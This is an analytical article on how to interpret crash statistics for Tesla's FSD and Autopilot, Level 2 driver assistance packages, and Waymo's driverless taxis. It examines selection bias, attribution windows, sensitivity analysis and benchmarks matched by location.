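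The dashboard contains some indirect evidence about selection. In Europe, Tesla's test drivers had instructions to intervene as little as possible, so they had less freedom than customers to use FSD only when driving was easy. On local roads, their cars braked automatically in an emergency 683 times per million miles, slightly more than the 654 for European customers driving manually. Among North American customers, the rate on local roads was 84% lower with FSD than with manual driving. This difference between the two regions is what one would expect if customers were choosing easy streets for FSD. But the European figure is based on 37 events in 54,000 miles, and test drivers may look for difficult streets. Also, on the other three classes of road, the test cars had at least 70% fewer emergency braking events per mile than customers driving manually.

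The trend over time suggests that easy miles do not explain all of FSD's advantage, which should otherwise have shrunk as people used it more in town. The highway share of FSD miles fell from 73% in early 2024 to 62% by October 2025. Yet between 2024 and 2025, FSD's rate of major collisions on urban collectors fell from 0.67 to 0.38 per million miles, while the manual rate hardly changed. Better software is the simplest explanation, but the number of FSD miles also more than quadrupled, so the mix of people using it may have changed.

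In 2024, FSD's collision rate on local roads was 1.04, about the same as the manual rate of 1.02. If drivers were already reserving FSD for easier streets, it was probably doing worse than they would have done there. FSD had only 14 collisions on local roads that year, too few to settle this.

Tesla's most dramatic result is for lane changes. For this comparison, it limited both groups to Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD, which removes some of the differences between drivers. On highways, FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes and manual driving had 528 in 106 million, so FSD's rate was 99% lower. For all minor highway collisions, FSD's rate was 52% lower.

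Selection probably explains some of this difference. As with Autopilot, a driver about to miss an exit may take over to force a lane change, which then counts as manual. FSD's ability to wait for a comfortable gap may also explain some of it, and Tesla's figures do not separate the two effects.

### Crashes after the driver takes over

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active at some point in the five seconds before impact. If FSD drifts towards a barrier, the driver takes over, and the car hits something eight seconds later, the crash would count as manual. The federal rule for reporting crashes involving such systems uses a 30-second window.

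The choice of window affects comparisons because a crash left out of FSD's record is counted in the manual driving record, which makes the benchmark look worse. Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the federal road safety agency in a letter whether it had examined Tesla's window (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They argued that dangerous behaviour by the system can force a driver to disengage it moments before a collision.

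The window is unlikely to account for FSD's whole advantage. On the dashboard's figures, about 350 major collisions would have to move from the manual record to FSD's for the two collision rates to be equal on the same roads. That is almost as many as the 382 already counted against FSD, and all 350 would have to fall between five and 30 seconds after a handover. Moving 100 would still shrink the advantage considerably, raising the ratio from 0.51 to about 0.65.

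A longer window can include crashes that have nothing to do with FSD. For example, a driver may switch it off normally on reaching a car park and scrape a pillar 25 seconds later. The federal agency uses 30 seconds to catch possible defects, and a false alarm does little harm for that purpose. For a comparison of rates, Tesla could publish the counts at five, 10 and 30 seconds so that readers can see how much they differ.

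Koopman and the senators also pointed out that Tesla's count can miss crashes that destroy the equipment that would report them. Koopman knew of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. These omissions make Tesla look safer in any comparison with federal figures, which do not depend on a signal from the car. They affect the comparison between FSD and manually driven Teslas less, because crashes go missing from both counts, unless a larger share of FSD's crashes destroy the equipment. Outsiders cannot check this because the federal agency does not require manufacturers to report miles driven and Tesla withholds details of the crashes it reports.

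### What the driver contributes

Even if these figures were perfectly corrected for driving conditions, they would not measure the software's performance alone. As Reuters' experts pointed out, Tesla is comparing human drivers with human drivers who also have FSD. When the system misses a red light and the driver brakes, the trip is counted as safe FSD miles.

FSD's collision rate reflects only the product of how often the system errs and how often the driver misses the error, so very different systems can have the same rate. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that FSD makes an error that would cause a major collision once every 100,000 miles, and drivers catch 98% of those errors. The collision rate is then one per 5 million miles, close to Tesla's headline figure. A system that made such an error once every million miles, with drivers who caught 80% of them, would have the same collision rate.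 Without a driver, the first system would crash ten times as often as the second.

In its submission to regulators, Tesla attributes the low collision rates to the whole arrangement, including driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over, and argues that judging FSD on its manoeuvres alone would be a mistake. This is a reasonable position for a system that regulators will allow only under supervision, but it is hard to reconcile with how Tesla's executives have used the figures. According to Reuters, the finance chief claimed that FSD was ten times safer just after the company launched its robotaxis, and Elon Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would soon let people text while driving. Driverless taxis and texting while driving both remove part of the supervision that helped produce the low collision rates.

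Drivers may also catch a smaller proportion of the software's errors as it improves, because people who see fewer errors have less reason to stay alert. The combined record of driver and software would then improve more slowly than the software itself, or even get worse.

### How strong an unrecorded factor would have to be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong the effect of an unrecorded factor, such as glare or rain, would have to be to explain FSD's whole advantage. A widely used version is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017.

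Suppose that hard moments are b times as dangerous as easy ones and a times as common in manual miles as in FSD miles. The most they can distort the ratio of the two crash rates is a factor of

ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the number at which a and b, if equal, could just account for the observed result. For an IRR below 1, take its inverse, R = 1 / IRR, and then

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

On local roads the IRR is 0.60, so R is 1.67 and E is 1.67 + √(1.67 × 0.67) = 2.7. Hard moments would have to be at least 2.7 times as dangerous as easy ones and at least 2.7 times as common in manual driving as in FSD driving. The last column repeats the calculation using the end of Tesla's 95% margin of error least favourable to FSD.

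| Class of road | IRR | E-value | E-value at the margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.55 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Arterial | 0.31 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Urban collector | 0.50 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Local access | 0.60 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

If one of the two associations is stronger, the other can be weaker. If hard moments were ten times as dangerous, they would need to be only 1.8 times as common in manual driving to explain the result on local roads. But the formula gives the greatest possible distortion, and a factor that affects only a small part of driving will usually distort the result much less.

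Suppose that 10% of manual miles on local roads are hard, that only 2% of FSD miles are, and that hard miles are ten times as dangerous as the rest. Manual driving would then have 1 + 9 × 0.10 = 1.9 times the crash rate of easy miles, and an FSD with no effect on safety would have 1 + 9 × 0.02 = 1.18 times that rate. The IRR would be 1.18 / 1.9 = 0.62, almost what Tesla found on local roads. The IRR on arterials is 0.31, so after adjusting for the same selection there, FSD would still have half as many collisions as manual driving (0.31 / 0.62 = 0.5).

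Nobody has published the real percentages. The one factor that Tesla did measure, the class of road, distorted the overall ratio by a factor of 1.29. The unrecorded factors would together have to distort it by a factor of about 1.97 to cancel the remaining advantage. That would be a large effect for selection within a class of road, but it is possible, since weather, darkness, traffic and the kind of owner could all bias the ratio in the same direction. An imbalance in easy miles could plausibly explain the whole advantage on local roads, but it would have to be much larger to do so on arterials.

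An E-value accounts only for confounders, not for crashes that a short window assigns to the wrong side. Those errors would add to any selection bias.

### European customers

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026, and four other countries soon recognised the approval. *Tesla Says FSD Supervised Is 5.2x Safer Than Manual Driving in EU* (Thai, 2026) reports Tesla's first figures for customers in the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium, up to 26 July. Tesla counted both FSD and manual driving only from the date of each country's approval.

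| | FSD, million km | FSD collisions | Manual, million km | Manual collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 41.9 | 0 | 429.3 | 88 |
| Other roads | 23.8 | 6 | 514.5 | 368 |

Customers drove 64% of their FSD kilometres on highways, compared with 45% of their manual kilometres. Tesla claims 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD, close to the raw ratio of 5.3 in these figures. If both were driven on the manual mix of roads, the ratio would be about 3.5. On FSD's mix, manual drivers would have had about 26 collisions to FSD's 6, a ratio of 4.3. With so few collisions, that ratio could fall anywhere from about 2 to 12 by chance alone.

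Tesla also claimed an 8.5-fold advantage on highways, where it recorded no collisions with Full Self-Driving engaged. Zero collisions cannot produce a finite ratio, but counting one collision instead would give about that figure. Manual drivers would have had between eight and nine collisions over the same distance, so luck is unlikely to explain the zero. However, the true advantage could be as low as threefold, even before any adjustment for easier driving conditions.

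By 1 September Tesla was claiming a figure of 4.1, according to Hesse (2026) in *Tesla legt neue Sicherheitsdaten zu FSD in Europa vor*. The fall from 5.2 five weeks earlier is unremarkable, since a few more collisions can change the result that much. Other reports left out the distance driven. Matta's *150 vs. 1* compared one FSD collision on Belgian roads other than motorways with 150 in manual driving, which means little without the distance for each group.

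According to the dashboard, Teslas under manual control also have 38–45% fewer major collisions per mile in Europe than on the same class of road in North America. At those European rates, drivers would have had about 435 major collisions over the miles FSD drove in North America, compared with FSD's 382. FSD's advantage falls to 12% overall and disappears on highways. Half the American crash rate is therefore not especially low by European standards, though this does not show how FSD would do in Europe, since American roads may simply be more dangerous.

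### What the regulators assessed

RDW based its approval on its own assessment, not on customers' records. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, over 1,000 test runs by RDW, and a comparison between recent Teslas without FSD and test vehicles that had used it in Europe. RDW's data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistics. Test runs avoid selection by customers because the tester decides where FSD must drive, including in bad weather and busy city traffic.

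Tesla's European test figures are much weaker evidence about rare crashes. Tesla reported no collisions "due to FSD" in this testing. The dashboard gives the mix of roads for about 756,000 of the test miles. On those miles, Tesla owners driving manually would have had about 0.8 major or minor collisions on average, and nearly half the time they would have had none. Tesla's wording also leaves out crashes that it blamed on something else, while the manual rate includes every crash.

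RDW concluded that FSD is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems, which does not establish that it is safer than manual driving. In June, RDW said FSD had covered about 24 million km in the Netherlands without "relevant incidents", a term it did not define. According to San Vicente (2026), in *« Pas d'incidents pertinents »*, RDW has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly, and by 30 November it had not needed to intervene over any such incident.

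Most of the evidence behind the approval is still not public. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* reported that RDW's general manager told journalists, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively". Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) found that Tesla had included its American sevenfold claim in a presentation to Swedish regulators and a link to its safety report in a letter to RDW. RDW responded that it does not rely on marketing claims, and NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that RDW denied being misled by Tesla.

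The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a watchdog group, says in its *Q&A* (2026) that EU member states may vote on wider approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 15 December 2026. Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. In a June 2026 letter, ETSC urged ministers to withhold recognition until there was meaningful safety evidence from Dutch roads and someone other than the manufacturer had answered ETSC's questions in public.

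## Comparing cars fitted with driver assistance instead of miles driven with it

Researchers can take the driver's choice of when to use the system out of a comparison by ignoring whether it was on. They count all the crashes of cars fitted with the system, over all their driving, and compare them with all the crashes of similar cars without it. If a driver switches the system off because rain has started and then hits a barrier, both the crash and the wet miles count in the fitted cars' record. Saving the system for easy roads therefore doesn't make it look safer, and researchers don't have to decide how soon after a handover a crash must happen to be attributed to the system.

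*A Closer Inspection of Tesla's Autopilot Safety Statistics* (Medium, 2018) defended this way of counting when Tesla was claiming one death per 320 million miles for cars equipped with Autopilot, whether or not it was engaged. The article argued that crashes after a handover belong in Autopilot's record because Tesla's design partly determines when drivers have to take over.

Clinical trials use the same principle when they compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, but trials assign treatment at random, whereas car buyers choose their own options. People who pay for driver assistance may be more careful drivers or may drive more on freeways. Carmakers also tend to bundle it with other safety equipment.

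### What else is in the package

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a partner of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), uses insurance claims for this kind of comparison. HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) covers 8.0 million insured vehicle years, each equal to one car insured for a year. It compares BMWs fitted with each package with BMWs that had none of these features, adjusting for the driver's age, sex and marital status, the model year, the state and several other factors. The table gives the change in property damage claims, which pay for damage the insured driver does to other people's vehicles and property.

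| Package | Change in claims | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Collision and lane warnings, automatic emergency braking | −12.8% | −15.8% to −9.6% |
| The same plus adaptive cruise control | −24.7% | −34.8% to −13.0% |
| The same plus lane steering and front cross-traffic alert | −25.0% | −28.8% to −21.0% |

Only the package in the last row is a Level 2 system. That row shows a 25% reduction in claims, but BMWs without lane steering had almost the same reduction, so the 25% can't all be credited to Level 2. Dividing one estimate by the other (0.750 / 0.753) gives 0.4% fewer claims for the step up to the Level 2 package. If the two estimates are independent, the margin of error on that figure runs from about 15% fewer claims to 16% more.

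Either adaptive cruise control or better emergency braking could explain the jump from 12.8% to 24.7%. Cicchino (2024) found in *Convenience or safety system?* that BMW's emergency braking was better on cars that also had adaptive cruise control. It used a camera as well as radar, and on some models it worked at any speed instead of only up to 35 mph. The claims data cannot separate the effects of the two systems. A newer study by HLDI (2025) has a similar problem with Mazda's packages, which combine adaptive cruise control with lane departure warning and automatic high beams.

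### A benefit where the system was hardly used

Jessica Cicchino, who heads research at IIHS, looked for a benefit that might not have shown up in insurance claims. She used police-reported crashes from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, involving BMWs of the same model years and 2017–19 Nissan Rogues, some of which had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system. She counted only crashes that Level 2 could plausibly prevent, in which the car rear-ended another or drifted out of its lane, and looked first at freeways and similar roads.

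Her benchmark was cars with emergency braking or lane departure prevention but no Level 2 system, so an IRR below 1 favours Level 2.

| Crashes | Crashes of Level 2 cars on freeways | IRR on freeways | IRR on roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 73 | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 69 | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 72 | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | no significant difference |

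Rogues fitted with ProPILOT had rates of both kinds of crash a quarter lower on freeways. The difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use such systems and ProPILOT's lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Statisticians call this slow-road comparison a negative control. ProPILOT should hardly affect crashes there, so a large difference points to something else about the cars or their owners.

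A system cannot prevent crashes that happen while it is off. To cut rear-end crashes on slow roads by 43%, ProPILOT would have had to be on in at least 43% of the situations that lead to them, even if it prevented every crash while it was on. In the earlier IIHS study of borrowed cars, Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for only 11% of their miles on main roads other than freeways.

Headlights are one likely cause. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues of those years had poorly rated headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have better headlights. The freeway difference in lane departures was largest in the dark, with an IRR of 0.57 (0.35–0.94). But better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, so the owners' driving habits probably matter too.

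The slow-road check has its own weakness. Cicchino estimated mileage from odometer readings, which don't show the type of road, so she divided both freeway and slow-road crashes by each group's total miles. If ProPILOT owners drove 40% of their miles on freeways and other Rogue owners 30%, the IRR per freeway mile would be 0.74 × 30 / 40 = 0.56. Her figures would then understate the benefit on freeways and overstate it on slow roads. She reasonably concluded that there was no convincing evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes. IIHS's president, David Harkey, went further and called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

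### Why a good system can leave almost no trace

Harkey's comparison is hard to justify from studies of this kind because they dilute any effect the system has. Suppose 20% of a car's expected crashes would happen while the system is in use, and the system prevents 30% of those. The car's total crashes then fall by 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. The other 80% are unaffected and add only noise.

With 200 crashes in each group, chance alone can easily move the ratio between them by about 20%. An estimate of 6% fewer crashes would have a margin running from 23% fewer to 14% more. Dividing both ends by the 20% share converts them to performance while the system is engaged, and the range then runs from over 100% fewer crashes to 72% more. A study that found "no significant effect" here would therefore leave open that the system could be preventing every crash while engaged, or increasing crashes by more than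 half.

A study needs about 4,000 crashes in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 6% reduction. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect half as large takes four times as many crashes.

The real share is probably well below 20%. Cicchino reports that only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures of the relevant kinds on interstate highways. If drivers used Level 2 half the time there, even a perfect system could prevent only about 3% of all crashes. A system that prevented 30% of those would reduce the total by 0.9%, and detecting a reduction that small would take roughly 190,000 crashes in each group. Insurance claims dilute the effect further because they include many scrapes in car parks.

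HLDI's first ProPILOT study covered just under 9,000 insured vehicle years, and Insurance-Canada.ca (2020) reported that its 12% fall in property damage claims was not statistically significant. The BMW study was far larger, but its range for the effect of adding lane steering, from 15% fewer claims to 16% more, is still too wide to show whether the feature helped. If the system was engaged for 20% of driving, that range would mean anything from about 70% fewer to 80% more claims while it was engaged.

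Cicchino counted only relevant freeway crashes, which raises the share that the system could affect but leaves far fewer crashes to count. Drivers also use these systems for only some of their freeway miles. She notes that owners who used Super Cruise at all used it for an average of 40% of their miles on roads where it was available, and nearly half of them used it for less than 10%. Nobody ever turned it on in 28% of the cars fitted with it. If drivers used a system for 40% of freeway miles and it prevented 30% of the relevant crashes in those miles, total relevant crashes would fall by 12%. Her BMW estimate, 11% lower with a margin from 32% lower to 17% higher, is about as consistent with that reduction as with no effect.

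If the question is whether fitting more cars with Level 2 would reduce crashes, the estimated effect should be diluted by owners who never switch it on, because they get no benefit.

### A more favourable reading

In *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*, Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024) distinguished studies of cars fitted with driver assistance from studies of its actual use. All four authors worked at the consultancy Exponent. They also warned that ignoring actual use can shrink the estimated effect and make it harder to detect, but they were more optimistic than IIHS. Every statistically significant result they found in crash and claims studies pointed to fewer crashes with Level 2 systems.

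That tally is less impressive than it sounds. It includes the BMW package, which had 25% fewer claims, but cars without lane steering had nearly the same reduction. Neither kind of study found a significant result for Super Cruise, and the comparison based on use had only eight relevant crashes.

Lennox and colleagues also applied Goodall's road correction to newer Tesla data, comparing Autopilot's crash rate with an estimated freeway rate for driving without it. In their regression, Autopilot's rate was about a fifth lower at the start of the series (8.4 below a rate of 40.4, p = 0.027), and the gap widened over time. They did not correct for the few miles driven on Autopilot off freeways, which makes Autopilot look slightly worse.

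The benchmark is a bigger problem because it comes from Tesla's report as consulted in May 2023, after an unexplained revision had roughly doubled the manual crash rate for early 2021. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it does not show that the manual rate or the borrowed road correction was right.

### The 40% drop that depended on missing miles

The best-known claim from this type of study came from the US government. After a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in a collision with a lorry in Florida in May 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated 43,781 Teslas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the case without finding a defect, stated that the crash rate had dropped by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. Fortune (2017) reported the figure as support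 for Elon Musk's claims about Autopilot, and Musk tweeted it.

NHTSA compared the same cars before and after installation and counted all miles, whether Autopilot was on or not. This removes the effect of drivers choosing when to engage it, and most of the differences between buyers. But the agency published neither crash counts nor mileages. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small research firm, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, sued, and received the data in November 2018, 641 days after its request. It published its analysis as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

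The cars had 86 crashes in which airbags deployed in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed (1.33 per million miles) and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards (0.81 per million), a fall of 39%, which matches the claim. But the mileage totals are doubtful. Tesla supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it, and for most cars these readings were missing or far apart.

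| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Million miles before | Airbag crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both present, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the one after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither, so NHTSA assumed installation before sale | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
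| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

NHTSA counted missing miles as zero. In the third and fourth rows, it included 18 crashes before Autosteer but no miles. Leaving out those crashes shrinks the fall in the crash rate from 39% to 22%. In the second row, it ignored the roughly 59 million miles driven between the two readings. If half of those miles came before installation, the remaining 22% fall disappears too. Quality Control Systems Corp. found the gap concentrated in cars with few recorded miles before Autosteer, which suggests that the undercount was mainly of miles driven before Autosteer.

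Only the cars in the first row had complete mileage. Their crash rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, an increase of 59%. This is poor evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. With 32 crashes before and 64 after, the uncertainty range for the increase is about 4% to 140%, and these cars are only 13% of the total. In the firm's own regression, cars driven further appeared less likely to crash, an odd result that made the firm doubt the data. Cars scrapped before they could receive Autosteer were also missing, which would make the earlier period look safer than it was.

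Even with perfect mileage data, a before-and-after comparison would have needed a control group. Tesla had introduced automatic emergency braking and other safety features before Autosteer, so some of the earlier miles were driven without features that were present for all of the later ones. NHTSA could have asked for data on Teslas of the same models and years that never had Autopilot, but it requested data only on cars that did. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Insurance Journal (2019) that an overworked agency had done "a back of the envelope calculation" that took on more significance than anyone intended.

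Insurance claims suggested a smaller benefit. Electrek (2018) reported HLDI's finding that the Model S with the full set of driver assistance features had 11% fewer property damage claims and 21% fewer injury liability claims than earlier cars without them. Adding Autopilot itself lowered claims for damage to the owner's car by 13%, as Quality Control Systems Corp. noted, but had no significant effect on the other four types of claim. These figures are based on how long each car was insured, so they do not depend on Tesla's odometer readings, but they also do not account for how far each car was driven.

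## Waymo's driverless taxis and human benchmarks matched by place and road

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. No driver can take over when rain starts, so the AI's record includes every mile and every crash of a trip. The selection is instead made by the company, which decides which cities to enter, which roads to use and what weather is too bad to drive in. Within those limits, passengers select further by choosing where and when to request a ride.

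These choices can bias a comparison in either direction. Staying off the road in a storm makes the taxis' record look better, while spending the evening in a crowded city centre makes it look worse. The benchmark has to come from people driving other cars, since nobody drives a Waymo taxi by hand on its ordinary trips.

### Building the human benchmark

The first step is to count the same thing for Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's rate counts each of its cars that crashes, per mile driven, but published human figures often count crashes, most of which involve more than one vehicle. According to Waymo, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a taxi fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to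 human drivers, as it is.

To match places, roads and vehicles, Waymo's researchers take police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the taxis operate, then exclude freeways, heavy trucks, motorcycles and parked cars. The choice of vehicles has little effect. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) report in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* that including every type lowers the national crash rate by about 5%.

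The federal road safety agency estimates that 60% of human drivers' crashes with only property damage and 32% of their injury crashes are never reported to police, whereas Waymo must report every crash in which anyone claims an injury. If police hear of only 68% of injury crashes, the true number is 1.47 times the recorded number (1 ÷ 0.68). Waymo applies this correction to the police figures for injury crashes, but not to those for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

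The 32% is a national estimate, and local reporting may differ. Scanlon and colleagues cite a comparison of police and hospital records in San Francisco in which 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants and 28% of severely injured pedestrians were missing from police reports.

The definition of a crash can matter more than any of these corrections. A study of 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco put the rate at one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million. That is about eleven times the police-reported rate on the city's streets, because the study counted minor damage too. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) thought some of the study's assumptions made human ride-hail driving look worse than it is.

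### Weighting by where and when the taxis drive

Streets within one county differ a good deal in risk. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. They then averaged those rates, weighting each cell by the miles Waymo drove there:

benchmark = Σ m(s) × h(s) / Σ m(s)

Here m(s) is Waymo's mileage in cell s and h(s) is the human crash rate there. This is indirect standardisation, with cells in place of road types. The benchmark is called dynamic because the weights change as the service grows.

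The table shows how many times higher the benchmark became after correcting for place, using 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024. Brackets give 90% margins of error.

| Area | Police-reported | Any injury | Airbag deployed | Serious injury or death | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1.38 (1.35–1.41) | 1.38 (1.34–1.42) | 1.32 (1.25–1.40) | 1.47 (1.32–1.65) | 1.10 (0.88–1.34) |
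| Phoenix area | 1.14 (1.13–1.16) | 1.19 (1.16–1.22) | 1.12 (1.09–1.14) | 1.20 (1.11–1.28) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |
| Los Angeles | 1.21 (1.18–1.24) | 1.34 (1.30–1.37) | 1.24 (1.18–1.30) | 0.99 (0.91–1.07) | 0.93 (0.72–1.15) |

In San Francisco, the police-reported benchmark rose from 5.86 to 8.08 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's taxis drove mostly in commercial districts and on the routes between them, where people crash more, while a larger share of human driving was in residential areas.

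San Francisco's multiplier was below 1 at first, when Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 miles in the city in the Sunset, a district with fewer crashes than the rest of the city. It passed 1 as the service spread to the north-east. Waymo's early fleet in Arizona, which served only the suburb of Chandler, had a multiplier of 1.01, compared with 1.14 for the cars that later covered central Phoenix. Comparing the San Francisco taxis with a county average would therefore have slightly overstated their safety at first and understated it later, even if their driving had never changed.

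Chen and colleagues separately corrected for time of day, but only in San Francisco. Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, when people drove 24.1% of theirs and had 1.25 times their average rate of police-reported crashes. In the morning rush, the safest period, Waymo drove 9.0% of its miles and people drove 14.9% of theirs. Adjusting the human benchmark to match Waymo's hours raised it by 7% for police-reported crashes, 5% for injuries, 16% for airbag crashes and 12% for serious injuries, and lowered it by 2% for deaths, a change well within the margin of error.

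The human mileage for this step dates from 2016 and covers all types of road. The two corrections also cannot simply be multiplied, because the busiest districts may be busiest at night. Waymo's published results correct only for place, because most human mileage figures are yearly averages. Cells of more than a square kilometre can still hide differences between neighbouring streets. Chen and colleagues expect larger cells to give a smaller correction, which would leave the benchmark too low if the taxis also drive disproportionately on the riskier streets within a cell.

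### Why a national benchmark counts against city taxis

The national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles covers freeways and country roads as well as city streets. A taxi service exactly as safe as San Francisco's drivers on the same streets would have had a rate of 8.08, nearly two and a half times the national rate. A service that crashed half as often as those drivers would still have looked more than 20% worse than the national average.

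The error runs the opposite way from the Autopilot case, in which the AI had the easier roads.

### The 56.7-million-mile study and the newest results

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied the correction for place to 56.7 million driverless miles on surface streets (all roads except freeways). They compared eleven types of crash with human benchmarks, regardless of who was at fault. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, Waymo's taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark. Waymo reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

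In September 2026, Waymo published results for 271.3 million miles driven up to the end of June. The table gives injury crashes per million miles. The margins of error, calculated from Waymo's rates and mileages, account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes.

| City | Miles (million) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 62–78% |
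| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 87–93% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 55–74% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 71–92% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 74–95% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's rates are similar in all five cities, but the human benchmarks differ more than threefold, so most of the variation in the reductions comes from the benchmarks.

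The under-reporting correction changes the overall result moderately. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Airbag crashes, which Waymo does not correct for under-reporting, show an 82% reduction. Waymo uses the same definition of these crashes for its own cars and for human drivers, while Reuters faulted Tesla for not using a consistent definition in its comparison.

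The newest results include those at 56.7 million miles and closely resemble them by type of crash. The taxis had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, 9 with cyclists instead of 65, and 8 with motorcyclists instead of 43. The smallest reduction was 48% (36–58%) for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169.

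The human benchmark changes from one report to the next. For injury crashes in San Francisco, it was 7.25 per million miles in Waymo's results up to March 2026 and 6.71 three months later. If the new miles alone caused the drop, human drivers would have to average about 4.3 injury crashes per million miles on the roads where Waymo drove those miles. That is plausible if the taxis were spreading into quieter suburbs, but a revision of the human data could also explain the drop.

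### An outside count

IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged each crash themselves instead of using the national under-reporting estimate. For *Rise of the machines*, they read descriptions of 736 crashes of automated vehicles from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes and counted all of these.

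That left 64 crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles on the same kinds of road, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (60–75%). Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's miles there gives a 67% reduction, so the mix of cities hardly affects the total.

Results varied widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human benchmark in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the two rates were about equal, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

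The San Francisco result shows that the area a benchmark covers can turn a modest advantage into a very large one. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, where human drivers had 2.40 crashes per million miles. Waymo drove mainly in the city itself and had 1.56. Waymo's rate would be 73% lower than the 5.86 that Chen and colleagues found for San Francisco County, and 81% lower than the 8.08 they found for the streets the taxis used. These two comparisons are rough, because Chen and colleagues used crash data from 2022 and counted only passenger vehicles.

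The mileage in the IIHS study also shows how much Waymo's 82% depends on its choice of cities. Los Angeles has more than half of the human miles in the four cities studied but only a quarter of Waymo's, and Waymo's advantage is smallest there. Weighting Waymo's latest injury rates and benchmarks by 2024 human mileage gives a reduction of about 75%. This figure better estimates what would happen if the taxis replaced human drivers across those cities, although it still assumes that Waymo's results would hold on streets it doesn't serve.

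### Cars hit from behind

Goodall found in 2021 that other vehicles hit automated test cars from behind at five times the human rate, an earlier example of the same problem. He compared test cars driven largely in cities with drivers across the United States in SHRP 2. A car in city traffic stops often, and each stop gives the driver behind a chance to hit it, while a national sample includes long stretches of road with few stops.

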